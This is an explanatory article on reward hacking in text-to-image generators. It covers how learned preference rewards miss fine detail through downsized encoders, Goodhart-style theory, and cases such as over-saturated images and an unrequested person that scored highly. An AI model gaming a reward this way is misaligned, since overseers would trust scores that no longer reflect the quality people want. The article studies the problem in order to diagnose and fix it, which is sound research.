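# Reward hacking through image features a learned reward model cannot see

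## How image generators are tuned with learned rewards, and what a reward can fail to see

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images from the internet. Many then tune it to produce pictures that people like better, using a second network called a reward model. The reward model scores an image, usually together with its prompt, and has learned to agree with human choices between pairs of images. Its score stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every image generated during training. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it stands for gets worse. This could happen through details that people notice but that hardly affect the score, such as a distorted face at the back of a street scene or a letter with a missing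 stroke.

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adds noise to real images and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. Many models do this on a latent, a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Developers add a second stage because the training objective measures how well the network removes noise but not whether people like the picture.

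### From choices between two images to a score

Learned reward models are trained on records of which images people preferred. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. The reward model PickScore was trained on 583,747 of these choices. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead hired annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt, and derived 136,892 pairs from the rankings.

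The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns these records into scores. Write r(A, c) for the score of image A under prompt c. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two images have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. During training, the developers adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the choice a person really made, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner, c) − r(loser, c)). PickScore also handles ties, with a training target of one half for each image. The later *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) predicts a mean and a spread for each score, to reduce the effect of uncertain or mistaken labels.

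The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, so a single score has no fixed meaning. Each pair records only which image won. If the winner had lovely light and a hand with six fingers, the training step raises the score of the whole image, including the six-fingered hand.

Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time on new prompts, compared with 68.0% for people who tried to guess the same choices. That is a good result for typical pairs, but it doesn't show how a property that rarely determines users' choices affects the model's score.

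### Three ways to use the score

The most direct method backpropagates the reward's gradient. Because a reward model is differentiable, its gradient shows how the score would change with each pixel and, in turn, with each weight of the generator. Xu and colleagues applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, running it for 40 denoising steps. Their algorithm runs the generator to a random point among the last ten steps, takes one more step while tracking gradients, predicts the finished image, scores it and sends the gradient back. They chose late steps because ImageReward's scores could not reliably separate good images from bad ones before about step 30. They also mixed in the original training loss for stability. Human raters preferred the tuned model to the original in 58.8% of comparisons. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) is another early example,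 and *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) applies a later version to the FLUX generator.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. The generator draws images with some randomness in the denoising steps, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The reward can therefore be something with no useful gradient, such as an object detector or a program that reads text. The usual objective is

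maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(tuned generator ‖ base model)

where the base model is the generator before reward tuning. The second term is the KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving its distribution of images away from the base model's, and β sets the price. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, describes a well-known case: a method called Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, with the benchmark's own detector as the reward.

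Best-of-n selection draws n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. Kirstain and colleagues found that raters preferred PickScore's selections to the model's plain output in 71.4% of cases. Bhatnagar estimated that best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much compute as generating one image from a tuned model, so 1,000 GPU-hours of tuning would save compute overall after about 134,000 prompts. Selection is also limited to the images that the base model produces in n tries. With 128 tries per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model needed up to 1,024 tries to solve half of those. This difference matters for reward hacking because tuning can move a generator towards images that the base model would almost never make.

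### When two images must tie

A reward model has two parts. The encoder, φ, turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, and the scoring head, g, turns those numbers into one score. For a fixed prompt,

r(x) = g(φ(x))

Any resizing of the image before it enters the network counts as part of φ. If two images x and x′ have φ(x) = φ(x′), then r(x) = g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)) = r(x′) for every scoring head g. More human choices therefore cannot break the tie as long as φ stays the same. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split between the two images even if everybody prefers x.

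The tie between x and x′ carries over to all three uses of the score. By the chain rule, the reward's gradient passes through the derivative of φ, so it has no component along pixel changes to which φ does not respond. In reinforcement learning, x and x′ receive the same reward, and best-of-n selection has no basis for choosing between them.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties have much the same effect. If φ(x) and φ(x′) lie a distance ε apart, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two scores differ by at most Lε. A lossy encoder is one that makes ε zero or tiny for images that people can tell apart.

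A reward model could plausibly miss small details because it scores a shrunken copy of the image. HPSv2, the reward model from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels and reduces it to 1,024 numbers. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels must first shrink until about 21 pixels become one. A face 40 pixels wide ends up about nine pixels wide, which is narrower than one of the 14-pixel patches into which the encoder cuts its input. How much of the face survives has to be measured.

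An unseen feature is a property of an image that people care about but that can change while leaving the score almost unchanged. Because the definition refers only to the score, it includes cases where φ(x) and φ(x′) differ but g maps them to nearly the same score. Optimisation does not necessarily harm an unseen feature, since a flat score gives no push in either direction. Whether harm occurs depends on further conditions.

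### Why a feature goes unseen

A reward model may miss a defect because its encoder has lost the detail. Pinterest, the image-sharing company, encountered a version of this problem in a system that extends product photos beyond their borders. Its engineers trained reward models to predict defects in the extended images. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026) reports that they raised the input size from 224 by 224 to 416 by 608 pixels, partly to capture fine-grained detail. A better scoring head could not have recovered detail that was removed when images were resized to the smaller input.

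The encoder's output may also contain a detail that the scoring head doesn't use. In PickScore and HPSv2, the head scores an image by the angle between its vector and the prompt's vector, so two images at the same angle get the same score, however much they differ otherwise.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) also provide experimental evidence in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*. For a given image, they checked whether a model scored the correct caption above a wrong one in tests of composition, position and counting. HPSv3 was right in 76.5% of cases, while the general-purpose model they name as its starting point was right in 89.4%. The model seems to have lost abilities during preference training, but the comparison is imperfect. Ma and colleagues trained all the weights of HPSv3, so the encoder may have changed along with the head. They also give the starting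 point as Qwen2-VL-7B, whereas Su and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Su and colleagues trained only the last four layers of another model on preferences, and its visual understanding still ended well below the original's. The earlier layers had not changed, so they still carried the information the original used, but the retrained layers had stopped using it. These tests concern objects and their arrangement, and results for fine texture could differ.

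The remaining possibility is that the human comparisons never captured the feature. Wu and colleagues list two such gaps in the data behind HPSv2. They did not study how image resolution affects preferences, and their prompts overlooked logos and graphic design. If annotators hardly ever compare two logos, the data can't show how bad they find a malformed letter.

The instructions given to annotators also affect the data. Under ImageReward's annotation guide, a picture in which a car's tyres had visibly come off the car scored 4 out of 7 for fidelity, provided that the whole looked coordinated. The same annotators flagged distorted bodies in about 21% of images on average across prompt categories, so such data do contain some information about errors of form. But these flags describe single images rather than choices between two. Su and colleagues point out that the images in a pair often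 differ in style, artifacts and correctness at once, so a model can predict many winners from style alone.

Each cause needs a different fix. A lossy encoder has to be replaced or given a larger input. If the head is at fault, retraining it may be enough. If the comparisons carry no information about the feature, someone has to collect new ones, because training a sharper encoder on the old data would do little to make the model use the extra detail. The causes can also occur together, and a score that doesn't change with the feature isn't enough to tell them apart.

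### Features that a reward sees and scores wrongly

Much of what people call reward hacking in image generation has a cause other than features the reward model cannot see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the open generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and got vivid pictures that became unrealistically over-saturated. Ma and colleagues saw excessive saturation when they used PickScore to select images over several rounds of refinement. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of tuning on HPSv3, the generator added a person the prompt didn't mention, and the image received a high score.

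The reward model's score responds to colour saturation, but it keeps rising after people start to object, so optimisation pushes images past that point. If the model could not detect a feature, its score would stay the same as that feature changed. A developer can correct excess colour without replacing the encoder, for instance by penalising saturation, because the encoder already captures the relevant information. Both faults can occur in one image, as when a picture has garish colours that the model rewarded and a melted hand that it did not detect.

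### The reward models and their inputs

Older reward models use CLIP or BLIP, networks trained on images and their captions. Newer ones use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

| Reward model | Encoder | Input, in pixels | How the score arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP, ViT-L | 224 × 224 | small network on combined image and text features |
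| PickScore (2023) | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 224 × 224 | product of image and prompt vectors |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 224 × 224 | product of image and prompt vectors |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 448 × 448 in training | small network, giving a mean and a spread |

The method used to resize an image for the reward model can remove further detail. For the first model in the HPS series, *Human Preference Score* (2023) describes shrinking the longest edge to 224 pixels and padding the rest, so a picture of 1344 by 768 pixels would fill only 224 by 128 pixels of the input.

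Vision-language rewards come in several designs, and many have no single fixed input size. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) puts a linear scoring head on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *RewardDance* (2025), the model compares two images and answers yes or no. *Lens* (2026) skips preference training and uses GPT-4.1-mini as a VLM judge, prompting it to return 1 or 0 for each criterion in a list. The formula r(x) = g(φ(x)) still applies to such a judge. The scoring head g is a whole language model, but it cannot recover information that the visual encoder φ dropped.

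All four models in the table remain in use. *Steepest Guidance* (2026), from September, steers FLUX and Stable Diffusion with ImageReward and PickScore. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore and HPSv2.1, an improved release of HPSv2, as rewards. Kao and colleagues tuned a generator on HPSv3, which by June 2026 had a successor, *HPSv3++* (2026).

Generators now produce images larger than these inputs. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), GPT-Image-2 is set to produce images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Studies of reward tuning often use smaller images, which narrows the mismatch. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 images in Bhatnagar's study, for example, measured 512 by 512. Even at that size, a 224-pixel encoder receives about one pixel for every five that the generator made.

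## Theory: when optimisation damages a feature the reward ignores

If the reward ignores small faces, an idealised form of reward tuning should leave them nearly as they were in the base model. An ignored feature can still get worse if it tends to be worse in high-scoring images, if it competes with rewarded features for something limited, or if real training departs from the ideal.

### What ideal tuning leaves alone

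For a fixed prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x. The distribution that maximises the KL-penalised reward, with β as the price of the penalty, is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) obtains this formula with Lagrange multipliers. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) has a shorter proof, which uses the definition of p* to rewrite the objective for any candidate distribution p:

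E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term on the right is the same for every p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p* is the only optimum. Ideal tuning therefore reweights the base model's images. If one image scores β points more than another, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, about 2.7.

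Since r(x) = g(φ(x)), all images with the same encoder output receive the same factor. Take the group of images for which φ(x) = z. Within this group,

p*(x | φ(x) = z) = p₀(x) · exp(g(z)/β) / Σ p₀(x′) · exp(g(z)/β) = p₀(x | φ(x) = z)

where the sum runs over all images x′ in the group. The reward factor cancels. Suppose that the encoder gives the same numbers to a whole group of street scenes, and that the base model draws the background face badly in 30% of them. After ideal tuning the share within the group is still 30%, however small β is.

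The same cancellation works when images are grouped by score, so it also covers details that reach the scoring head but don't affect the score. It holds for best-of-n selection too, as long as ties are broken at random.

Tuning changes how often low-scoring and high-scoring images appear. If bad faces occur in 30% of low-scoring images and 50% of high-scoring ones, shifting probability towards high scores makes bad faces more common overall. In the ideal case, the average quality of an ignored feature can change only in this way.

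### Correlation with what the reward measures

A simple model makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Let v be the quality that the reward measures and h the hidden quality that it ignores. Suppose that across the base model's images, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is −0.3. Then h falls by 0.3 on average for each one-unit increase in v.

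If the score is v itself, the factor exp(v/β) raises the mean of v by 1/β and leaves its spread unchanged. With β = 0.5, the mean of v rises by 2 standard deviations and the mean of h falls by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If people object to any image with h below −2, this fall in the mean more than triples the share they object to, from 2.3% of the base model's images to 8.1% of the tuned model's.

Best-of-16 selection gives a similar result. The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so v rises by that amount and h falls by about 0.53. Drawing 256 images raises the gain in v only to about 2.8 and the loss in h to about 0.85. If v and h were uncorrelated, h would not change, and if their correlation were +0.3, h would improve by the same amounts.

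People may still prefer the tuned images overall. If they care equally about v and h, the sum v + h rises by 1.4 when v rises by 2. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general result of this kind. They write the proxy M as the true goal G plus an error ξ, and let G and ξ be jointly normal and possibly correlated. When one keeps only cases where M exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

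m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a and b are the variances of G and ξ, and c is their covariance. In the example above G = v + h and M = v, which gives a = 1.4, b = 1 and c = −0.7. The goal therefore rises by 0.7 for each unit of v, in agreement with the direct calculation.

The outcome can be worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. For one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. These results concern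 thresholds that grow without limit, whereas PickScore and HPSv2 have a maximum because they depend on an angle. In practice, a correlation measured on ordinary images may still not hold among the highest-scoring ones.

Selection experiments with real generators are a good test of this mechanism because they leave the generator unchanged. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used several scoring models to select images from FLUX.1-dev. One was an aesthetic predictor, which does not receive the prompt and so cannot measure whether the image matches it. With a budget equivalent to about 96 images per prompt, selecting with this predictor raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38, while CLIPScore, a measure of how well image and prompt match, fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

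On a second set of prompts, the same kind of selection lowered a measure of whether objects had the requested textures from 0.629 to 0.583 and raised the measure for spatial relations from 0.243 to 0.259. The aesthetic predictor's score did not depend on either request, so the difference presumably came from what attractive FLUX images look like. These measures concern agreement with the prompt, and the direction of the effect could be different for fine detail, such as a face or a letter.

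Selecting with ImageReward, in contrast, raised CLIPScore to 0.74 and the texture measure to 0.736, and slightly raised the aesthetic score to 5.81. An older comparison, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), used five reward models to select from pools of 16, 64 and 256 images. The images chosen with BLIP-2 got worse as the pool grew, and some of ImageReward's choices showed objects that were only partly in view. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't measure how common it is.

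Before any training, researchers can check what correlation predicts. They can generate images with the base model, have people rate the hidden detail, and plot the average rating at each score. This curve predicts how the detail will change under best-of-n selection and under ideal tuning for any β. If a tuned model's images have worse faces than base images with the same prompt and score, correlation alone cannot explain the difference.

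### Trade-offs over something limited

Economists have long studied a different reason for neglect that arises when a worker who is paid for one task has less time for the others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) builds a general model of such trade-offs. A state of the world, s, has L attributes, and each attribute k has a lower bound b_k. People's utility U and a cost function C both rise strictly with each attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. An optimiser maximises a proxy that rises strictly with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. For an image generator, the proxy might include composition and colour but leave out lettering.

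Their Theorem 1 covers any such proxy that is continuous. If the optimisation converges to a state s*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some missing attribute k is above its lower bound at s*. Lowering k slightly strictly reduces the cost, so an attribute j that the proxy does include can be raised while keeping the state feasible. The proxy ignores the drop in k but rises with j, so the new state has a higher proxy value than s*. This contradicts the assumption that s* maximises the proxy.

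Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only A and B.

Suppose that the system starts with A = B = 2 and C = D = 6.78 (values chosen here for illustration), which uses up the whole budget. Utility is then about 17.6. If A and B rise together while C and D fall together, utility climbs to 20 when all four equal 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point, so optimisation continues. It ends with A = B = 7.07 and C = D = 0, where the proxy and utility are both 14.1, which leaves utility lower than it was at the start.

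The sum of squares rises with each attribute only above zero, so the example fits the model's assumptions with lower bounds at zero, and the loss stops at 14.1. Theorem 2 identifies when the loss can become arbitrarily large. It has two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u.
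- The lower bound of at least one missing attribute must be low enough. Otherwise the attribute reaches its minimum before the loss outweighs the gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the first condition holds, then for any u, optimising the proxy pushes utility to u or below when the lower bound is low enough. They also prove the converse. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition. The utility added per unit of resources must fall with each further gain in an attribute and eventually approach zero.

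In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that these conditions don't identify when a proxy does harm in practice. In one example, utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, but the proxy includes only x. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. Optimisation ends near x = 4.25, y = 0. From a start at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but from a start at (2, 2) it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though y has fallen to its minimum. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a lower limit, which seems too strict, since proxies can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

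Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the reward ignores starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. This seems plausible for lettering in generated posters, because few people would accept illegible text in exchange for better lighting. It is less plausible for the texture of a distant wall.

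### Do images involve such trade-offs?

The proof of Theorem 1 requires that reducing a missing attribute always frees resources for a rewarded one. This is mostly not true of finished images. A well-formed hand and a beautiful sky occupy different pixels, so a photograph can have both. But if a larger main subject raises the score, the faces behind it get fewer pixels, and very strong contrast can erase fine texture.

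In Ma and colleagues' experiment with FLUX, selecting images for either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other. Ranking images by a combination of these two scores and ImageReward raised both, the aesthetic score to 6.06 and CLIPScore to 0.77. FLUX's ordinary output therefore left room to improve both at once. Each score rose less than when it was the sole criterion, because a single choice from a finite pool had to serve several aims. This shortfall is a missed improvement rather than damage, since both scores were still higher than the base model's.

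The generator has limits, such as a fixed number of weights and denoising steps. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns. They prove that dimensions the evaluation does not cover receive no more effort than they would under the true goal, and that they receive less when returns follow the same curve in every dimension.

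For example, suppose two dimensions are equally important and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the system's behaviour gives the unevaluated dimension half the weight of the other, that dimension receives 20% of the effort instead of 50%. Wang and Huang compare this outcome with the best possible allocation, not with the system before training, so an unevaluated dimension could still improve while receiving too little effort. They also note that correlated dimensions can "free-ride" on effort spent elsewhere, which weakens the distortion. For instance, better anatomy in large figures might carry over to small ones. How far a model's fixed set of parameters behaves like a budget of effort is an empirical question.

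Where trade-offs exist, they will often appear late. While a generator's images are far from their limits, the visible and hidden qualities can improve together. They conflict only near the highest scores, so a positive correlation among ordinary images could turn negative there. The hidden detail should then hold steady or improve at first, and decline as the score approaches its ceiling. Researchers could also test for a trade-off by adding a term for the detail to the reward. If both the detail and the original score reach their previous best levels, the trade-off did not cause the damage.

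### Features that count too little

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider proxies that omit an attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently from how people do. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded and focus on its Pareto frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove (Theorem 6.1) that a proxy that rises with every attribute can lead to a state worth η or less to people if and only if the frontier contains such a state.

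To apply this to image rewards, let a be the quality of composition and b the quality of lettering, with a² + b² ≤ 100, and suppose that people value a + b. The best outcome for them is a = b = 7.07. If the reward is a + 0.1b, giving lettering a tenth of its proper weight, the optimum is a = 9.95 and b = 1.0, close to the b = 0 that would result if the reward ignored lettering. So if images do involve trade-offs like this, the reward model needs both a sharper encoder and a scoring head that gives the recovered detail enough weight.

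Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with people almost everywhere. They prove that, when the set of states is continuous, such a proxy can be catastrophic no matter how small the permitted disagreement is. They construct one by adding a very narrow peak at the state people like least. Optimisation eventually concentrates on the peak, although a test on randomly chosen states would almost never find it. A reward model that predicts human choices well on typical image pairs could in principle have such peaks.

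These results show that bad proxies exist but not how often training produces one, as Cross and colleagues make clear. They describe the peaked proxy as not particularly natural. The results also concern the limit of unlimited optimisation. The Boltzmann optimiser, one of those they discuss, has the same form as p* with optimising power k = 1/β, so a finite KL penalty corresponds to finite power. A narrow peak at a state the base model almost never produces would matter little until k became large.

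### When training falls short of the ideal

The calculation of p* treats the probability of each image as something that training can adjust separately. A real generator uses the same weights for skies, hands and letters. Let θ stand for these weights. After a small training step of size η along the reward's gradient, the average hidden quality changes by approximately

η · (∇θ E[h] · ∇θ E[r])

The dot product compares the direction in weight space that improves the hidden detail with the direction that raises the reward. It can be positive or negative, and there is no general reason for it to be zero. Pixel changes that the encoder discards don't affect the reward, but the weight change that improves a sky may also alter the pixels of a face. It can also affect images for other prompts, so tuning on landscapes might change the hands in portraits. Researchers can test for this with types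 of prompts they left out of training.

Accidental changes are probably harmful more often than helpful, since there are many more ways to draw a malformed hand than a good one. If the base model's weights are close to the best available for drawing hands, the harm from a small random move grows with the square of the distance moved. If the moves at successive steps are also independent, the average squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so twice as many steps cause about twice the harm. The first assumption is only roughly true, because the original training never optimised hands as such.

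A distinctive sign of this drift is that the detail can keep getting worse after the score has stopped rising. A useful control would be to tune the same generator with randomly assigned scores, using steps of similar size. Random scores contain no information about the images, so if the detail still declined, neither correlation with the reward nor a trade-off could explain it.

Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective corrects the drift. Every distribution over top-scoring images is equally good, whether or not the hands are well formed. The penalty can correct the drift because the KL divergence depends on the whole image, including the parts that the encoder discards. If β is very small, however, the correction may be too weak to matter during a training run.

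The penalties used in practice also differ from the one in the ideal formula. A common one, described in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024), adds up the KL divergences of the individual denoising steps, which measures the change in the entire path from noise to image. Another common penalty applies to the velocity, the direction in which the network moves a noisy image at each step. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), it controls the distribution of finished images only indirectly and penalises changes to the path even if the finished images stay the same.

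*Adjoint Matching* (2024) identifies a further problem: simply adding a KL penalty to the denoising process does not generally produce p*. Training can change what the generator does with a given starting noise, but it cannot change how often that noise is drawn. Each starting noise n therefore has its own normalising constant Z(n), and the optimum becomes

p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · E[1/Z(n) | x]

where the last factor is an average over the starting noises from which the base model reaches image x. Two images with the same encoder output can have different values of this factor, so the cancellation that protected unseen details no longer holds exactly.

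For example, suppose two starting noises are equally likely, and tuning multiplies the weight of high-scoring images by 10 and leaves the weight of low-scoring images unchanged. Noise A leads half the time to a street scene with a good face and half the time to another high-scoring picture. Noise B leads half the time to the same scene with a bad face, which gets the same score, and half the time to a low-scoring picture. After tuning, noise A still produces the good face 50% of the time, because both of its outcomes gained equally, but noise B produces the bad face 91% of the time. The share of these scenes with the bad face therefore rises from 50% to about 65%. If the faces were swapped, tuning would have made the good face more common. The problem disappears if the starting noise carries no information about the finished image, because Z(n) is then the same for every noise.

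Some methods also replace the reference model during training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) examines DiffusionNFT, whose ideal result is the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward. If the developer makes this result the new reference, the next round applies another such factor, so the reweighting accumulates. In the Gaussian example, a round that raises v by 0.5 lowers h by 0.15. Ten such rounds lower h by 1.5, even though the generator stays close to its current reference throughout.

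Bhatnagar's comparison of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its Flow-GRPO version gives a way to measure how far real training departs from simple reweighting. Bhatnagar ran both models from the same 32 starting noises on each of 398 prompts and checked whether the images matched the prompt. The tuned model produced a correct image in 51.7% of the cases where the base model had failed, but failed in 7.7% of the cases where the base model had succeeded.

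If tuning multiplied the weight of correct images by a fixed factor, the odds of a correct image would rise by about the same factor on every prompt. On average they rose about sixfold. Applying one such factor to all prompts predicts 61.5% correct images, but the tuned model reached 68.0%. Sampling noise also left 69% of the variation between prompts unexplained. Part of this mismatch may arise because the study's judges differed from the detector used as the training reward. Still, the mismatch suggests that a single reweighting of the base model poorly describes what training did.

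The study also found that objects were smaller in the tuned model's pictures, although the reward did not target size. They covered 17% of the image on average, compared with 30% in the base model's pictures. Smaller objects leave fewer pixels for detail. They may also be easier to count or to place side by side, in which case a correlation between small size and high reward would explain the change. One could test this by comparing the tuned images with base images that received the same reward on the same prompt. If objects were just as small in those base images, reweighting the base model's outputs would be enough to explain the change. If they were larger, training must have shrunk them.

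## Measurements of what image encoders throw away

When objects shrink, as they did in Bhatnagar's tuned model, the reward model has fewer pixels from which to score them. Researchers can measure how much information about an object an encoder keeps without attaching a reward to the encoder. The first loss of information occurs before the network runs.

### Shrinking the image to fit

When a 1024-pixel image is shrunk to fit a 224-pixel input, a face 64 pixels wide shrinks to 14 pixels. That is the width of one patch in a common vision transformer, a network that computes a vector of numbers for each patch of its input. Lettering 20 pixels high shrinks to about 4 pixels.

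Resizing reduces the face from 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values to 14 × 14 × 3 = 588. A large vision transformer uses 1,024 or more numbers per patch, which is enough to hold those 588 values, so the bottleneck is the resizing. The smaller grid is too coarse for any pattern that repeats at intervals shorter than about nine pixels in the original, which affects skin texture, fabric and the thin strokes of small letters.

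In *TokBench*, a benchmark of how well compressed images preserve faces and text, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set the minimum size at 5 by 5 pixels for a legible character and 25 pixels for a recognisable face. They assumed the first value and chose the second after looking at resized faces and testing a face-recognition model on them. The face and letters in the example are below these thresholds, but would exceed them at HPSv3's training input of 448 pixels, where they would measure 28 and about 9 pixels. However, the thresholds are for identifying a person or a letter, not for detecting flaws. A badly misplaced eye might still change a 14-pixel face enough to affect the encoder's output, and a subtle flaw might vanish even at 28 pixels.

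*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders by connecting each to the same language model, and its results give an idea of how much input size matters. SigLIP 2, a recent encoder trained largely on captions, comes in versions for several input sizes. Going from the 224-pixel to the 384-pixel version raised the score for reading documents from 15.7 to 24.6, and the score for questions about text in images from 37.6 to 46.6. The score on GQA, a test of general questions about a scene, rose only from 52.2 to 52.6.

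Replacing OpenAI's original CLIP encoder with SigLIP 2 at 224 pixels raised the two reading scores by only 1.6 and 5.0 points. A larger input therefore helped more with lettering than a newer encoder did. The 384-pixel version also divides the image into 729 patches instead of 256, so part of its advantage may come from having more vectors.

### Why squared error neglects small details

The autoencoder that produces a generator's latents contains a different kind of encoder, trained together with a decoder that reconstructs each image from its latent. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the original. The simplest measure of that difference is squared error, summed over all pixels.

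A face 64 pixels square covers 1/256 of an image 1024 pixels square. If the whole image comes out one brightness level too dark, the total squared error is the same as if every pixel of the face were wrong by 16 levels, because 256 × 1² = 16². Nobody would notice the first error, but the second could visibly distort the face.

The linear case shows which information such training keeps. Suppose that the encoder can store K numbers per image and that both networks are linear. Let the principal directions of the pixel data have variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. Leaving out a direction adds its variance to the expected squared error. The best encoder therefore keeps the K directions with the largest variances, and its error is

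λ_(K+1) + λ_(K+2) + … + λ_D

In photographs, the largest variances come from broad changes in brightness and colour, and the smallest come mostly from fine detail. Reducing K therefore removes fine detail first.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the high-variance directions are also the useful ones. They used TinyImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They projected all training and test images onto a chosen set of directions and trained a new classifier on the filtered images. With the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier reached 45% accuracy. With the bottom directions, which held only about 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%.)

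Another experiment used autoencoders trained on ten ImageNet classes, some with an added classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, classifiers that used the latents ranged in accuracy from 50% to almost 90%. A developer therefore can't tell from reconstruction error alone how easily another network could use the information in the latents.

Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, accept the numbers but dispute the interpretation, because the bottom set contains far more directions than the top set. In CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs with 3,072 colour values each, five directions hold 90% of the variance and the other 3,067 share the rest. When they compared bands with equal numbers of directions, the top band was the most informative, and the last band gave only 20% accuracy on ten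 classes. Their explanation is that the information is redundant, so almost any subset of directions contains a good deal of information about an object's class.

This seems right, and it weakens the idea that recognition depends mainly on fine detail. But losing fine detail can still do harm. A dog's outline, colour and fur all indicate its class, so an encoder can lose one of these and keep the others. But a missing letter stroke shows in only a few pixels, and the image may contain no other evidence of it.

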